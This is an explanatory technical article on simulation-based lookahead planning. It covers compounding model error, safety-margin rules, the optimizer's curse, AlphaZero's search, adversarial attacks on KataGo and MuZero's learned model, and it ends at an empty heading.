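# Simulating actions before taking them: multi-step lookahead and how large a safety margin it needs

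## How an agent tries out actions in a simulator, and how prediction errors add up

In lookahead, an agent simulates sequences of actions it could take and compares the predicted outcomes before acting. The agent may be a chess program, an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, a robot arm, or software that fills in forms on websites. Operators of chemical plants and oil refineries have used a version called model predictive control since the 1980s. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that living things carry working models of the world in their minds and try out actions on those models first.

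A mistake that could destroy a robot or kill someone in the real world wastes only a little computing time in a simulator. But simulators can be wrong, and an agent that relies on a wrong one usually finds out after it has acted. More simulation will not settle when it is acceptable to act, so anyone who uses lookahead has to decide that based on what the simulator predicts and how wrong it may be.

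### The planning loop

Consider a wheeled robot that carries parcels through an office building with an open staircase. Twice a second it goes through the same loop.

1. It observes. From its cameras and wheel sensors it works out its present *state*, meaning the facts that bear on what happens next: here position, heading and speed.
2. It proposes sequences of *actions*. One action is a steering-and-speed command that lasts half a second, so ten of them cover the next five seconds. The number of steps, ten, is the *horizon*, written H.
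3. It simulates each sequence. The *simulator* takes a state and an action and returns a predicted next state. The robot feeds that predicted state back in with the second action, and so on up to the tenth. One such chain is a *rollout*.
4. It scores each rollout, for instance by how near the robot ends up to the lift and whether it fell on the way.
5. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, and only the first. Then it observes again and plans again from wherever it now is. This is *replanning*.

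*Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) expresses the middle of the loop in one line of mathematics: among all action sequences of length H, find the one that minimises a cost J, which depends on the predicted states, the actions and the goal. This is hard because there are so many sequences. With five possible commands per step, there are 5¹⁰ ten-step sequences, nearly ten million, so planners usually examine only some of them. Chess and Go programs have the most advanced methods for searching through very many possibilities.

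A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state, such as "within half a metre of the edge, steer away from it". A rollout can follow a policy instead of a fixed list of commands, so that the simulated robot's actions depend on the states it reaches. A *value function* estimates how well things will go from a given state onward. Planners use it to score the last state of a rollout, because otherwise the plan's score would leave out everything beyond the horizon.

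In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested a planner on sixteen manipulation tasks with simulated robot arms. The planner looked five steps ahead and chose the actions whose predicted states came closest to a target. When it used the real simulator of the task as a perfect predictor, it succeeded 92% of the time with the target five steps away, but only 41% of the time with the target twenty steps away. The success rate fell because closeness to the target is a poor measure of progress when the arm must first make a detour, for example to position its gripper before it grasps. At twenty steps, a simulator learned from data did about as well as the perfect one, at 40%.

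The same experiments indicate how much replanning helps. With a learned simulator and distant goals, planning without any new observations succeeded in 23% of episodes. Replanning raised this to 30%, and rollouts long enough to reach the goal raised it to 47%. Using nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration did best, at 76%, but this requires an expert. Long horizons are therefore useful, but they give prediction errors more steps in which to build up.

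### Exact simulators and learned ones

The rules of chess are an exact simulator because they determine the position that follows each move. The delivery robot has no exact simulator. Its designers might write down equations of motion and guess the friction of the floor, or train a neural network on recorded drives to predict the next state. A simulator learned from data is called a *world model*. Both kinds of simulator will have some *model error*, the difference between what the simulator predicts and what actually happens.

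A small prediction error in one step grows over ten. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Misra and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two causes. The simulator is imperfect, and from the second step onward its input is imperfect too, because that input is its own previous output. That output may be an impossible state, such as a robot standing halfway inside a wall. The training data contained no such state, so there is no reason to expect the simulator to make a sensible prediction from it.

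### How far a rollout drifts from reality

For a fixed policy, there is a simple bound on how large the error can get. Suppose that in every state the simulator's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most ε in *total variation*, which is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions assign to any event. For example, if the robot's wheels slip 5% of the time in reality and 4% of the time in the simulator, the total variation distance is 0.01.

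Two distributions that differ by ε overlap in the remaining 1 − ε of their probability. We can therefore pair the random draws of a real rollout and a simulated one so that, from a shared state, both move to the same next state with probability at least 1 − ε. The rollouts are still identical after t steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵗ, so the probability that they differ by then is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, which is never more than tε.

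Now give the robot a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and call the sum over H steps the return. It collects the first reward in the starting state, which the real and simulated rollouts share, so there is no error there. After t moves the rollouts have separated with probability at most tε, and once they have separated the two rewards can differ by at most 1. The expected rewards at that step therefore differ by at most tε. Adding up gives

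0 + ε + 2ε + … + (H − 1)ε = εH(H − 1)/2.

With ε = 0.01, the predicted return is off by at most 0.45 out of 10 at a horizon of ten steps, and by at most 12.25 out of 50 at fifty steps. Making the horizon five times longer makes the bound about 27 times larger.

This bound is slightly too pessimistic, and for long horizons it is absurdly so. At step 200 it puts the chance of separation at "at most" 200%. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, repair it by keeping (1 − ε)ᵗ instead of rounding it off to a straight line. For exact rewards the finite-horizon bound becomes H − (1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ)/ε. The numbers for ε = 0.01 are:

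| Horizon H | Largest possible return | εH(H − 1)/2 | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 50 | 12.25 | 10.50 |
| 200 | 200 | 199 | 113.40 |

The limit on the error cannot be lowered without knowing more about the simulator, because a simple example reaches it. Suppose the real robot stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, but the simulator moves it, with probability ε at each step, into a state that gives a reward of 0 and has no exit. The predicted return is then lower than the real one by exactly the amount in the right-hand column.

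Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, mostly meet this result in a form without a fixed end. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1, and 1/(1 − γ) serves as an effective horizon. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved the original *simulation lemma* in 2002. In the version that Lobel and Parr give, rewards lie between 0 and 1, the simulator's rewards are off by at most ε_R, and its transition probabilities are off by at most ε_T. The values of the same policy in the simulator and in the world then differ by at most

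ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

Lobel and Parr measure ε_T as the sum of absolute differences between probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance. If ε is instead the total variation distance and the rewards are exact, the bound is γε/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this is 99 out of a possible 100, so it rules out almost nothing. Their tight version gives just under 50.

The absolute error in the lemma grows with the square of the effective horizon. As a share of the largest possible return, it grows linearly, because longer tasks also have more reward available. In the table, this share is 4.5% at ten steps and 24.5% at fifty. Two published descriptions of the lemma are therefore compatible. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the growth quadratic, while Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement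 Learning*, calls it linear.

Jiang's version also averages the simulator's error over the states that the policy visits in the real world. This matters for planning because a simulator may predict the car park very badly and still evaluate a route that stays in the corridor very well.

### A rule for acting

The same argument works for harm. If the robot falls in the real rollout and not in the simulated one, the two must have separated somewhere along the way, and over H steps that has probability at most Hε. The real probability of a fall is therefore no greater than the simulated probability plus Hε. This suggests a rule: act only if

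simulated probability of harm + Hε ≤ risk tolerance,

where the *risk tolerance* is the largest probability of harm that the people responsible are willing to accept. The term Hε is a *safety margin*, expressed in probability.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.02 and the robot has two routes to the lift. In the simulator, it never falls on either one. The direct route takes ten steps along the edge of the staircase, over a polished floor where wheel slip is hard to predict and ε = 0.01. The rule forbids this route because 0 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.10, which is five times the tolerance. The detour takes twenty steps along a carpeted corridor where ε = 0.0005. The rule allows it because 0 + 20 × 0.0005 = 0.01. The detour passes despite being twice as long because its error per step is a twentieth as large.

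The direct route may be perfectly safe, but the robot's simulator is not accurate enough to show it. The margin Hε is calculated as if every discrepancy ended in a fall, whereas most discrepancies near a staircase presumably leave the robot a few centimetres from where it expected to be. For a plan with no simulated falls and a tolerance of 0.02, the rule permits at most two steps when ε = 0.01 and at most forty when ε = 0.0005. Designers can use the rule to calculate how many more steps a better simulator would allow.

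Two of the numbers in the example are doubtful. The first is the simulated risk of zero. A simulated probability of harm is usually estimated from a finite number of rollouts, and the simulated risk could easily be 0.02 even if a hundred rollouts produce no falls. The detour leaves 0.01 of the tolerance unused, so the robot needs about 300 rollouts without a fall to be 95% confident that the simulated risk is below 0.01.

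The other is ε, which is much weaker. Even in a world without chance, where wrong predictions can be counted, it would take about 6,000 correct predictions in a row from corridors of the same kind to support ε = 0.0005 at 95% confidence. In a partly random world, there are no individual wrong predictions to count, only differences between distributions. Jiang points out that total variation error is hard to estimate or minimise directly. Networks are usually trained to reduce the squared distance between the predicted and actual states, which can be small even when the total variation error is large. He uses this to explain why learned simulators are notorious for compounding errors in practice, despite favourable theoretical results. In his view, errors accumulate over steps no worse than the theory allows, but the one-step error was never small in the sense that the theory requires.

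### When small errors stay small

Total variation can treat a predicted position that is one millimetre off as completely wrong. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a world that moves a point left or right at random by a fixed amount c₁, and a simulator that moves it by c₂. However close c₁ and c₂ are, the total variation distance can be 1, its maximum. For a robot near an edge, it is more natural to measure how far the predicted position is from the real one.

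So let ε now be a distance. In a deterministic system, each simulated step lands within ε of where the real step would have landed from the same starting point. Suppose also that any existing gap between two states grows by at most a factor L when the robot takes the same action in both. If the simulated and the real position are a distance e apart, then one step later they are at most Le + ε apart: the old gap multiplied by L, plus one fresh error. Starting from no gap at all, after H steps the distance is at most

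ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1).

(For L = 1 the sum is simply Hε.)

How errors accumulate depends on L, the most by which one step can multiply an existing error. If L = 1.2, as it might be for a pencil balanced on its point, a one-step error of 1 cm can grow to as much as 26 cm after ten steps and almost 1.9 m after twenty. If L = 0.8, as it might be for a marble in a bowl, the total never exceeds 5 cm, however long the rollout. Engineers can often add feedback that brings L from above 1 to below 1, which is how a quadrotor can follow a planned path without its errors continuing to grow.

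Asadi and his co-authors also prove the bound for random systems, using a measure of distance between distributions that accounts for how far apart the outcomes are. Their L is the smaller of the simulator's factor and the real world's. They show that the bound is tight for deterministic linear systems.

If the values 1 cm and 1.2 are correct, a safety margin of 26 cm is enough for all ten steps: a path that stays more than 26 cm from the staircase in the simulator will stay on the floor in reality. The early part of the path needs less room, since the bound after three steps is under 4 cm. A planner that requires 26 cm from the start rules out some safe paths, and in a narrow corridor it could find no permissible path.

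A simulator with a small average distance error still needs such a margin. Jiang shows that distance is a justified measure of a simulator's quality when the value function is smooth, so that nearby states have similar values. This condition holds in the middle of a corridor, but it fails at the top of a staircase, where the robot most needs it, because one centimetre there separates a good state from a terrible one.

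An agent can also predict several steps ahead in a single jump. Asadi, Misra and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each number of steps ahead, so that every prediction starts from the real present state instead of an earlier prediction. Their bound on the value error for this multi-step version counts an early error once, while the bound for the usual one-step simulator counts it again in each later step. The advantage depends on how hard it is to learn a long jump directly, and measurements suggest that it appears only when predicting far enough ahead. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares two predictors trained on recordings of robot arms. The step-by-step rollout was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the single long jump was more accurate from about one and a half seconds.

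### Why the plan that looks best is overrated

So far, we have considered one policy or action sequence, fixed in advance. A planner instead compares many and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. This selection makes prediction errors a bigger problem, even when the simulator is right on average about each plan.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name. Suppose a planner estimates the values of ten equally good plans, and each estimate is unbiased, with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. The planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is the one with the most favourable error. On average, that estimate exceeds the plan's true value by 1.54σ. The average excess is 0.85σ for three plans and about 2.5σ for a hundred.

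The result also holds when the plans differ in true value. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a two-line proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best plan, and its true value is no higher, so it is overrated by at least as much. Because the truly best plan's estimate is unbiased, that plan is overrated by zero on average, so the chosen plan is overrated by zero or more on average.

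Real differences between plans reduce the expected disappointment, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their paper included a case with three options whose true values are spaced Δ apart. After a reader found an error in the results, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced them in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*. When Δ equals one standard deviation of the estimation error (σ), the planner picks the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54σ on average, not the 0.22σ first reported.

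The effect is also smaller when the errors are correlated. If the simulator underestimates how slippery every floor in the building is, all plans look better than they are by a similar amount, and picking the best adds little extra bias. The margin still needs a separate allowance for the shared error.

If anything, the independent-error calculation is too optimistic for lookahead. A planner may go through thousands of action sequences, with an optimiser steering the search towards those that score well. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) says the search concentrates on sequences where the learned simulator's errors make the outcome look better than it would be. Such errors can be rare in the recorded data, so a test on that data can show a low average error even though the optimiser will still find them.

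*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that the planner's loss depends on the largest gap between predicted and true cost among all the plans it considers, so average prediction error is the wrong thing to measure. If no plan's predicted cost is off by more than D, the chosen plan is at most 2D worse than the best available one, because the simulator can have underestimated the chosen plan's cost by D and overestimated the best plan's by D. Lobel and Parr derive the same factor of two for policies.

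The rule "simulated risk plus Hε" therefore still holds despite the optimizer's curse, but only if ε holds in every state that any candidate plan could lead to. The bound then covers every candidate, including the one the planner picks, however the planner found it. If ε is an average over test drives, the rule has no such protection, and the planner will tend to pick plans for which the true error is higher than ε.

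The number of rollouts needs a similar correction. The 300 rollouts without a fall were enough for one plan chosen in advance. If the robot tests a hundred plans and keeps one that never fell, there are a hundred chances for an unsafe plan to pass by luck. To keep 95% confidence for all of them together, the robot needs about 760 rollouts for each plan. That is a modest increase, and more computing can solve this problem but not the one with ε.

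Smith and Winkler propose trusting noisier estimates less. Before the analysis, the decision maker writes down how good plans of this kind usually are and how widely they vary, then uses Bayes' rule to move each estimate towards that prior average. If the plans' true values vary as much as the estimation errors, each estimate moves halfway to the average. With the right prior, the expected disappointment disappears. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply these probabilities, and for a new robot in a new building the prior may be a guess.

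His alternative is to set a minimum acceptable result and choose the plan that could tolerate the largest error, relative to its typical error, and still reach that minimum. Suppose the minimum is 6. Plan A has an estimated value of 10 and a typical error of 4, and plan B has an estimated value of 8 and a typical error of 1. Plan A can tolerate one typical error and plan B can tolerate two, so B is preferable despite its lower estimate. If the minimum is 9, A is preferable because B's estimate is already too low. The procedure doesn't use probabilities, so it can't be used to estimate how likely the error is to exceed the tolerable amount. Still, it seems better suited than ranking by estimated value to a planner that must put avoiding harm ahead of doing well.

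### What else a margin may have to cover

The robot can be wrong about where it is now as well as about what happens next. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes the general case, in which the true state is hidden and the agent uses partial observations to maintain a belief, a set of probabilities over the states it might be in. If that belief differs from the correct one by η in total variation, the sum in the rule becomes simulated risk + η + Hε. An error in the starting position grows like any other error. With L = 1.2, an initial uncertainty of 5 cm becomes 31 cm after ten steps, on top of the 26 cm that the simulator's own errors may contribute, so better localisation could help this robot more than a better simulator.

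Missing data can hide model error completely. The Shanghai team note that the most important events (safety-critical failures and rare faults) may never appear in a fixed set of training data. Test data collected in the same way would not contain them either, so an ε estimated from such data can be very small simply because nothing went wrong during recording.

Other people are harder to simulate. If a colleague might step out of a doorway, the simulator can sample her movements from records of how people walk in that corridor, and errors in those records count towards ε. This works as long as she would have walked the same way without the robot. If she slows down, waves it through or tries to squeeze past, her behaviour depends on the robot's plan, and records made without a robot in the corridor are little help in predicting it. An opponent is even harder to simulate, because someone who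 gains from the robot's mistakes will look for the situations in which its simulator is wrong. Past frequencies then put no limit on the error, however carefully they were collected.

Finally, the rule covers only the harms that the designer has listed. Suppose the detour passes a glass cabinet and the simulator is exact, so ε is zero. The simulator could predict in every rollout that the robot will break the glass. If the designer listed falls as harm but forgot about cabinets, the simulated probability of harm and the margin are both zero, and the rule permits the detour. A larger Hε would make the robot more cautious about long routes in general, including harmless ones, without addressing the cabinet in particular. The designer has to include damage to the cabinet in the scoring before any error bound can protect it.

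## Chess and Go programs: exact rules and too many possibilities

A program that plans moves in chess or Go avoids most of the delivery robot's problems. It can use the rules to simulate every move exactly, so its model has no error. Both players see the whole board, unlike in poker. The rules also define winning and losing, so designers don't have to list possible harms and risk missing one. A program that could follow every line of play to the end of the game would need no safety margin. No computer is fast enough to do that, so programs stop partway and estimate who is winning, and they can lose when those estimates are wrong.

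### How fast the possibilities multiply

White can open a chess game with 20 different moves and Black has 20 replies, so there are 400 ways to play the first two moves. Later, a typical position has about 35 legal moves. Go players place stones on a board with 361 points, and there are almost 17 billion ways to place the first four.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, examined about 70 million positions per second. At that speed, with 35 moves per position, a program could try every sequence of five moves in under a second, but trying every sequence of ten moves, five by each side, would take more than a year. Working out the right move for every position in advance is even less realistic. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of chess positions at 10⁴⁷,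 and Stockfish would need more than 10³¹ years to visit each of them once. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the number of Go positions at about 10¹⁷².

Programs can save effort because different orders of the same moves often lead to the same position. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor, 2020) describes a method whose computation grows with the number of distinct states it can reach instead of the number of sequences. Chess programs also stop examining a move as soon as they find one reply that refutes it. If they try the best replies first, they can look about twice as deep for the same effort, but twenty moves is still far from the end of most games.

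In games with dice, and in most real tasks, one action can also lead to many different next states. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, proved that a planner needs to look at only a tiny fraction of them. Their method tries each of the A available actions C times in the simulator, which gives A × C sampled next states. It repeats this from each of those states until it is H steps deep. Then it works backwards, calculating the value of each action as its reward plus the discounted average value of its C samples, and the value of each state as the value of its best action.

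The C and H needed for a given accuracy do not depend on the number of states, so a world with 10¹⁷² states is no harder for this method than a world with a thousand. But the running time is exponential in the horizon, as Kearns and colleagues acknowledge. The method draws about (A × C)ᴴ samples. With five actions and ten samples of each, that is 125,000 samples for three steps and almost 16 billion for six. If the discount factor γ is 0.95 and the planner may ignore at most 1% of the possible return, it has to look 90 steps ahead, which takes about 10¹⁵³ samples.

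The main obstacle is the length of the lookahead, so programs usually stop the search early and use a value function to estimate the outcome from that position.

### How AlphaZero searches

AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It is given the rules of each game, whereas its successor MuZero had to learn a simulator from experience. AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move, which reflects how promising the move looks, and a value for the position between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The program uses both to grow a tree of positions through *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each simulation has four steps.

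1. Selection. Starting from the current position, the program follows moves through the part of the tree it has already built. At each position it takes the move with the highest score, using the formula below.
2. Expansion. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds it.
3. Evaluation. The network estimates the value of the new position and the probabilities of the moves from there. Older programs played random moves to the end of the game instead, which is where "Monte Carlo" comes from.
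4. Backup. The program passes the value back along the path and updates the average for every move on it. The sign flips at each turn because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

The score of move *a* in position *s* is

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average value that earlier simulations returned after playing *a* in *s*, or 0 if there were none. P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move. N(s) counts the simulations that have reached *s*, including the one that added it to the tree, and N(s, a) counts those that continued with *a*. The number c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. The first term is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. The second is a bonus that shrinks each time the program tries the move and grows slowly while it tries others.

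Take a position with three legal moves, A, B and C. The network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and c is 1.5. The first five simulations might go like this:

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Value returned | New average for that move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.15 | A | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | A | −0.5 | −0.20 |
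| 3 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.26 | B | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.30 | B | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.34 | B | 0.4 | 0.30 |

The network ranks A highest, so the search starts there. The second simulation goes one move deeper and finds a strong reply for the opponent, which brings A's average below zero. The search then switches to B. If the search stopped here, the program would play B, the move with the most visits.

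The search has not tried C yet, but C's bonus is growing, so with these numbers it would try C soon. If the network had instead given C a probability of only 0.001 and B's average stayed at 0.30, C's score would overtake B's only after about 40,000 simulations. A program without time for that many would miss C even if it were the winning move. The network can therefore cause a mistake by giving a position the wrong value or by steering the search away from the positions that matter.

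AlphaZero's network learns only from games the program plays against itself. DeepMind's *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and Go* gives training times of about nine hours for chess and thirteen days for Go. Scientific American reported that AlphaZero played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, winning 155, losing six and drawing the rest. According to the 2017 preprint, AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined almost 900 times as many. A good value function can evidently replace a lot of lookahead, at least against an opponent that is simply trying to play well.

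### How errors in the value function affect the choice

How much can a planner lose if its value function is wrong? Let ε_V be the largest error of the value function in any state. Assume that the simulator is exact and that the search finds the best plan within its horizon. A planner that looks one step ahead then loses at most

2γ/(1 − γ) · ε_V

compared with perfect play, a result that Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, take from earlier work. The 2 arises as it did for whole plans in the previous section. The estimate concerns the next state, so it counts for γ. The planner may make the same mistake at every later step, and this gives the factor 1/(1 − γ).

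Looking further ahead replaces estimates with simulated rewards and postpones the point at which the planner has to rely on the value function. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an H-step lookahead chooses the same action as a one-step lookahead with a better value function, namely the one obtained by working backwards through the other H − 1 steps. Each of those steps shrinks the largest error by a factor of γ. If the planner replans at every step, its loss is therefore at most

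2γᴴ/(1 − γ) · ε_V.

Sikchi and colleagues prove a smaller bound, 2γᴴ/(1 − γᴴ) · ε_V, for a planner that carries out all H steps before it plans again. With γ = 0.95, the two bounds allow the following losses, as multiples of ε_V:

| Horizon H | Replanning at every step | Carrying out all H steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 38 |
| 10 | 24 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 0.17 |

Replanning has the worse guarantee because a replanning agent uses its value function at every step and may switch plans each time. In the worst case, it gives up a little reward to head towards a state that the value function overrates, drops that plan one step later for another overrated state, gives up reward again, and never reaches any such state. An agent that sticks to its plan for ten steps can make this mistake only once in those ten steps. Replanning is still useful when the simulator is inexact, because new observations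 correct the simulator's errors. In a game, the program has to wait for the opponent's reply before choosing its next move anyway.

The full bound of Sikchi and colleagues has two more terms, one for a search that misses the best plan and a model-error term that grows with the horizon. When an agent with a learned simulator looks further ahead, it therefore reduces the effect of errors in its value function but adds model error. A chess program has exact rules, so looking further ahead only takes more computing time. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that, with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, a long enough lookahead gives perfect play however bad the value function is. This is because the remaining error from the value function eventually becomes smaller than the gap between the best action and the next best, so it can no longer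 change the choice.

These bounds give no useful guarantee for chess or Go. A win after 200 moves is worth as much as a win after 20, so γ is 1 and the multiplier for replanning is infinite. For tasks of fixed length without discounting, Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor analyse a planner that keeps updating its value function, with an error of at most ε in each update. Its shortfall per attempt eventually drops to at most 2ε times the number of lookahead lengths that fit into the task. With 200 steps and a lookahead of ten, that is 40ε. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the shortfall can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.025. All these bounds also use the largest error in any state, which nobody can measure in a game with 10¹⁷² states.

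### How trained adversaries beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues looked for states with large errors in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns and searches much like AlphaZero. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player, but during training and play it could run KataGo's network on any position. It used the outputs to predict KataGo's moves in its own search.

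Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this attack completely.

The researchers then trained another adversary against the patched program, and it exploited a deeper weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones, which it eventually captures because KataGo's network is very inaccurate at evaluating whether such groups are safe. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won all 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo without search, and 97.3% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. A program's *exploitability* is how much a best-responding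 opponent could gain compared with perfect play. If perfect play would win half of these games, KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 simulations was at least 47 percentage points.

More search lowered the adversary's win rate, but slowly. The adversary still won 82% of games when its opponent ran a million simulations per move, and 72% at ten million. Each figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate at ten million could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

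The adversary otherwise plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it, but its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. People have since used the same strategy against several other strong Go programs, so the weakness is not limited to one network.

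KataGo predicted the board correctly after every sequence of moves it considered in these games, but its evaluation failed. For most of a typical lost game, it estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring. Exact rules eliminated the model error but not the evaluation error, which was presumably close to the largest possible in the last of these positions.

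The rule from the previous section allows an action if the simulated probability of harm plus Hε is within the risk tolerance. With exact rules, ε is zero, so the margin Hε is also zero. If the harm is losing the game and the tolerance is 2%, the rule approves any move that KataGo gives a 99% chance of winning. But KataGo had not simulated those games to the end. Most of its estimate came from its value function, so the rule needs another term for the value function's error in the positions where the search stops. If this term were estimated from ordinary games, it would be small, because KataGo judges ordinary positions very well. Against an opponent that looks for positions KataGo misjudges, the term would have to be almost 1, and the rule would then forbid every move.

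### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved network, and it used a slightly different version of the attack to win 47% of games at 4,096 simulations per move.

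Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more thorough defences would hold. They attacked later KataGo networks that had received over twice as much of this training. They also ran nine rounds of an arms race, in which they alternately trained an adversary to beat the current defender and the defender to beat the latest adversary. New adversaries beat both kinds of defender:

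| Defender | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |

The 91% result comes from a trick unrelated to the ring attack. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking a stone back. The trick works less well when KataGo searches more. All the other results in the table come from variants of the ring attack. The variants look nearly the same to a human and are equally easy for a human to defend against, but a defender that had learned to handle one could still lose to the next.

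The defences helped somewhat. Win rates at high levels of search are well below those against the original KataGo, and the adversary that reached 42% needed 26% as much computing power as its victim. But the adversary that reached 81% needed less than 5%, which is little for an attack on a program that had just been through nine rounds of training against such attacks.

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether KataGo's type of neural network was the cause by replacing it with a vision transformer. The new program played at a professional level but also lost to ring attacks. They now suspect that the cause is self-play, because a program that only plays equally strong copies of itself may rarely reach the positions it misjudges, and a copy that misjudges the same positions will not exploit them. The May 2024 network, the newest they tested, lost more than half of its games to the adversary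 while running about a thousand times as many simulations per move as they estimate it needs for superhuman play.

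## MuZero: planning with rules learned from experience

KataGo had an exact simulator and lost because its evaluation failed. Most tasks have no rule book, so a planner has to learn its simulator from experience, which reintroduces model error. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind program that searches much as AlphaZero does but learns from play what each move leads to.

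### Three learned functions

MuZero consists of three neural networks. The *representation* function turns recent observations into a block of numbers called the hidden state. In Go, its input is the last eight board positions, and in Atari video games, it is the last 32 screens and the actions that led to them. The *dynamics* function takes a hidden state and an action and returns the next hidden state and the reward for that step. The *prediction* function takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each action and a value, as AlphaZero's network does.

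MuZero uses its dynamics function as the simulator. It encodes the real position once, then builds its search tree entirely from hidden states. AlphaZero used the rules to find the position after a move, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero gets a list of legal moves only for the actual position. Deeper in the tree it could consider illegal moves, but these soon become improbable because they never occur in its training games. It can also search past the end of a game, where it has been trained to keep predicting the final result.

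For training, MuZero stores the games it has played. It picks a moment in a stored game, encodes the observations up to that moment, and feeds the next five actions of that game through the dynamics function one after another. Researchers call this unrolling. At the start and after each step, MuZero compares its predictions with the record:

- the reward with the reward that the game actually gave;
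- the value with the final result in a board game, or in Atari with the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows them;
- the action probabilities with the share of simulations that the search spent on each action at that point in the game.

Training adjusts all three functions together to minimise the sum of these errors over all the steps, plus a small penalty on large network weights. The prediction at the fifth step depends on five consecutive uses of the dynamics function, so training on an error there changes how the function handles its own earlier outputs. A simulator trained on single steps isn't trained to handle its own outputs.

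### Why MuZero does not predict the next screen

MuZero's training never compares the hidden state with the next board or screen. An Atari screen at MuZero's resolution has 27,648 numbers, many of which describe scenery. A simulator that has to reproduce them all can have a low average error and still mispredict a bullet a few pixels wide. Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that planning with predicted pixels takes too much computing in large problems, and that earlier learned simulators used most of their capacity on detail that might not matter.

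A simulator is *value-equivalent* if it gives the right values for a chosen set of policies, whatever its states look like. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that fewer simulators qualify as the set of policies and value functions grows, until only the true one is left. A value-equivalent simulator can therefore give wrong values for policies outside the chosen set.

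This makes a safety margin harder to set. The delivery robot could keep 26 cm from the staircase because its simulator predicted positions. MuZero's hidden states don't correspond to positions, so nobody can measure their error in centimetres. A designer could train an extra output to predict falls, but would then have to test that output on the plans the search chooses.

### Results, and the effect of more search

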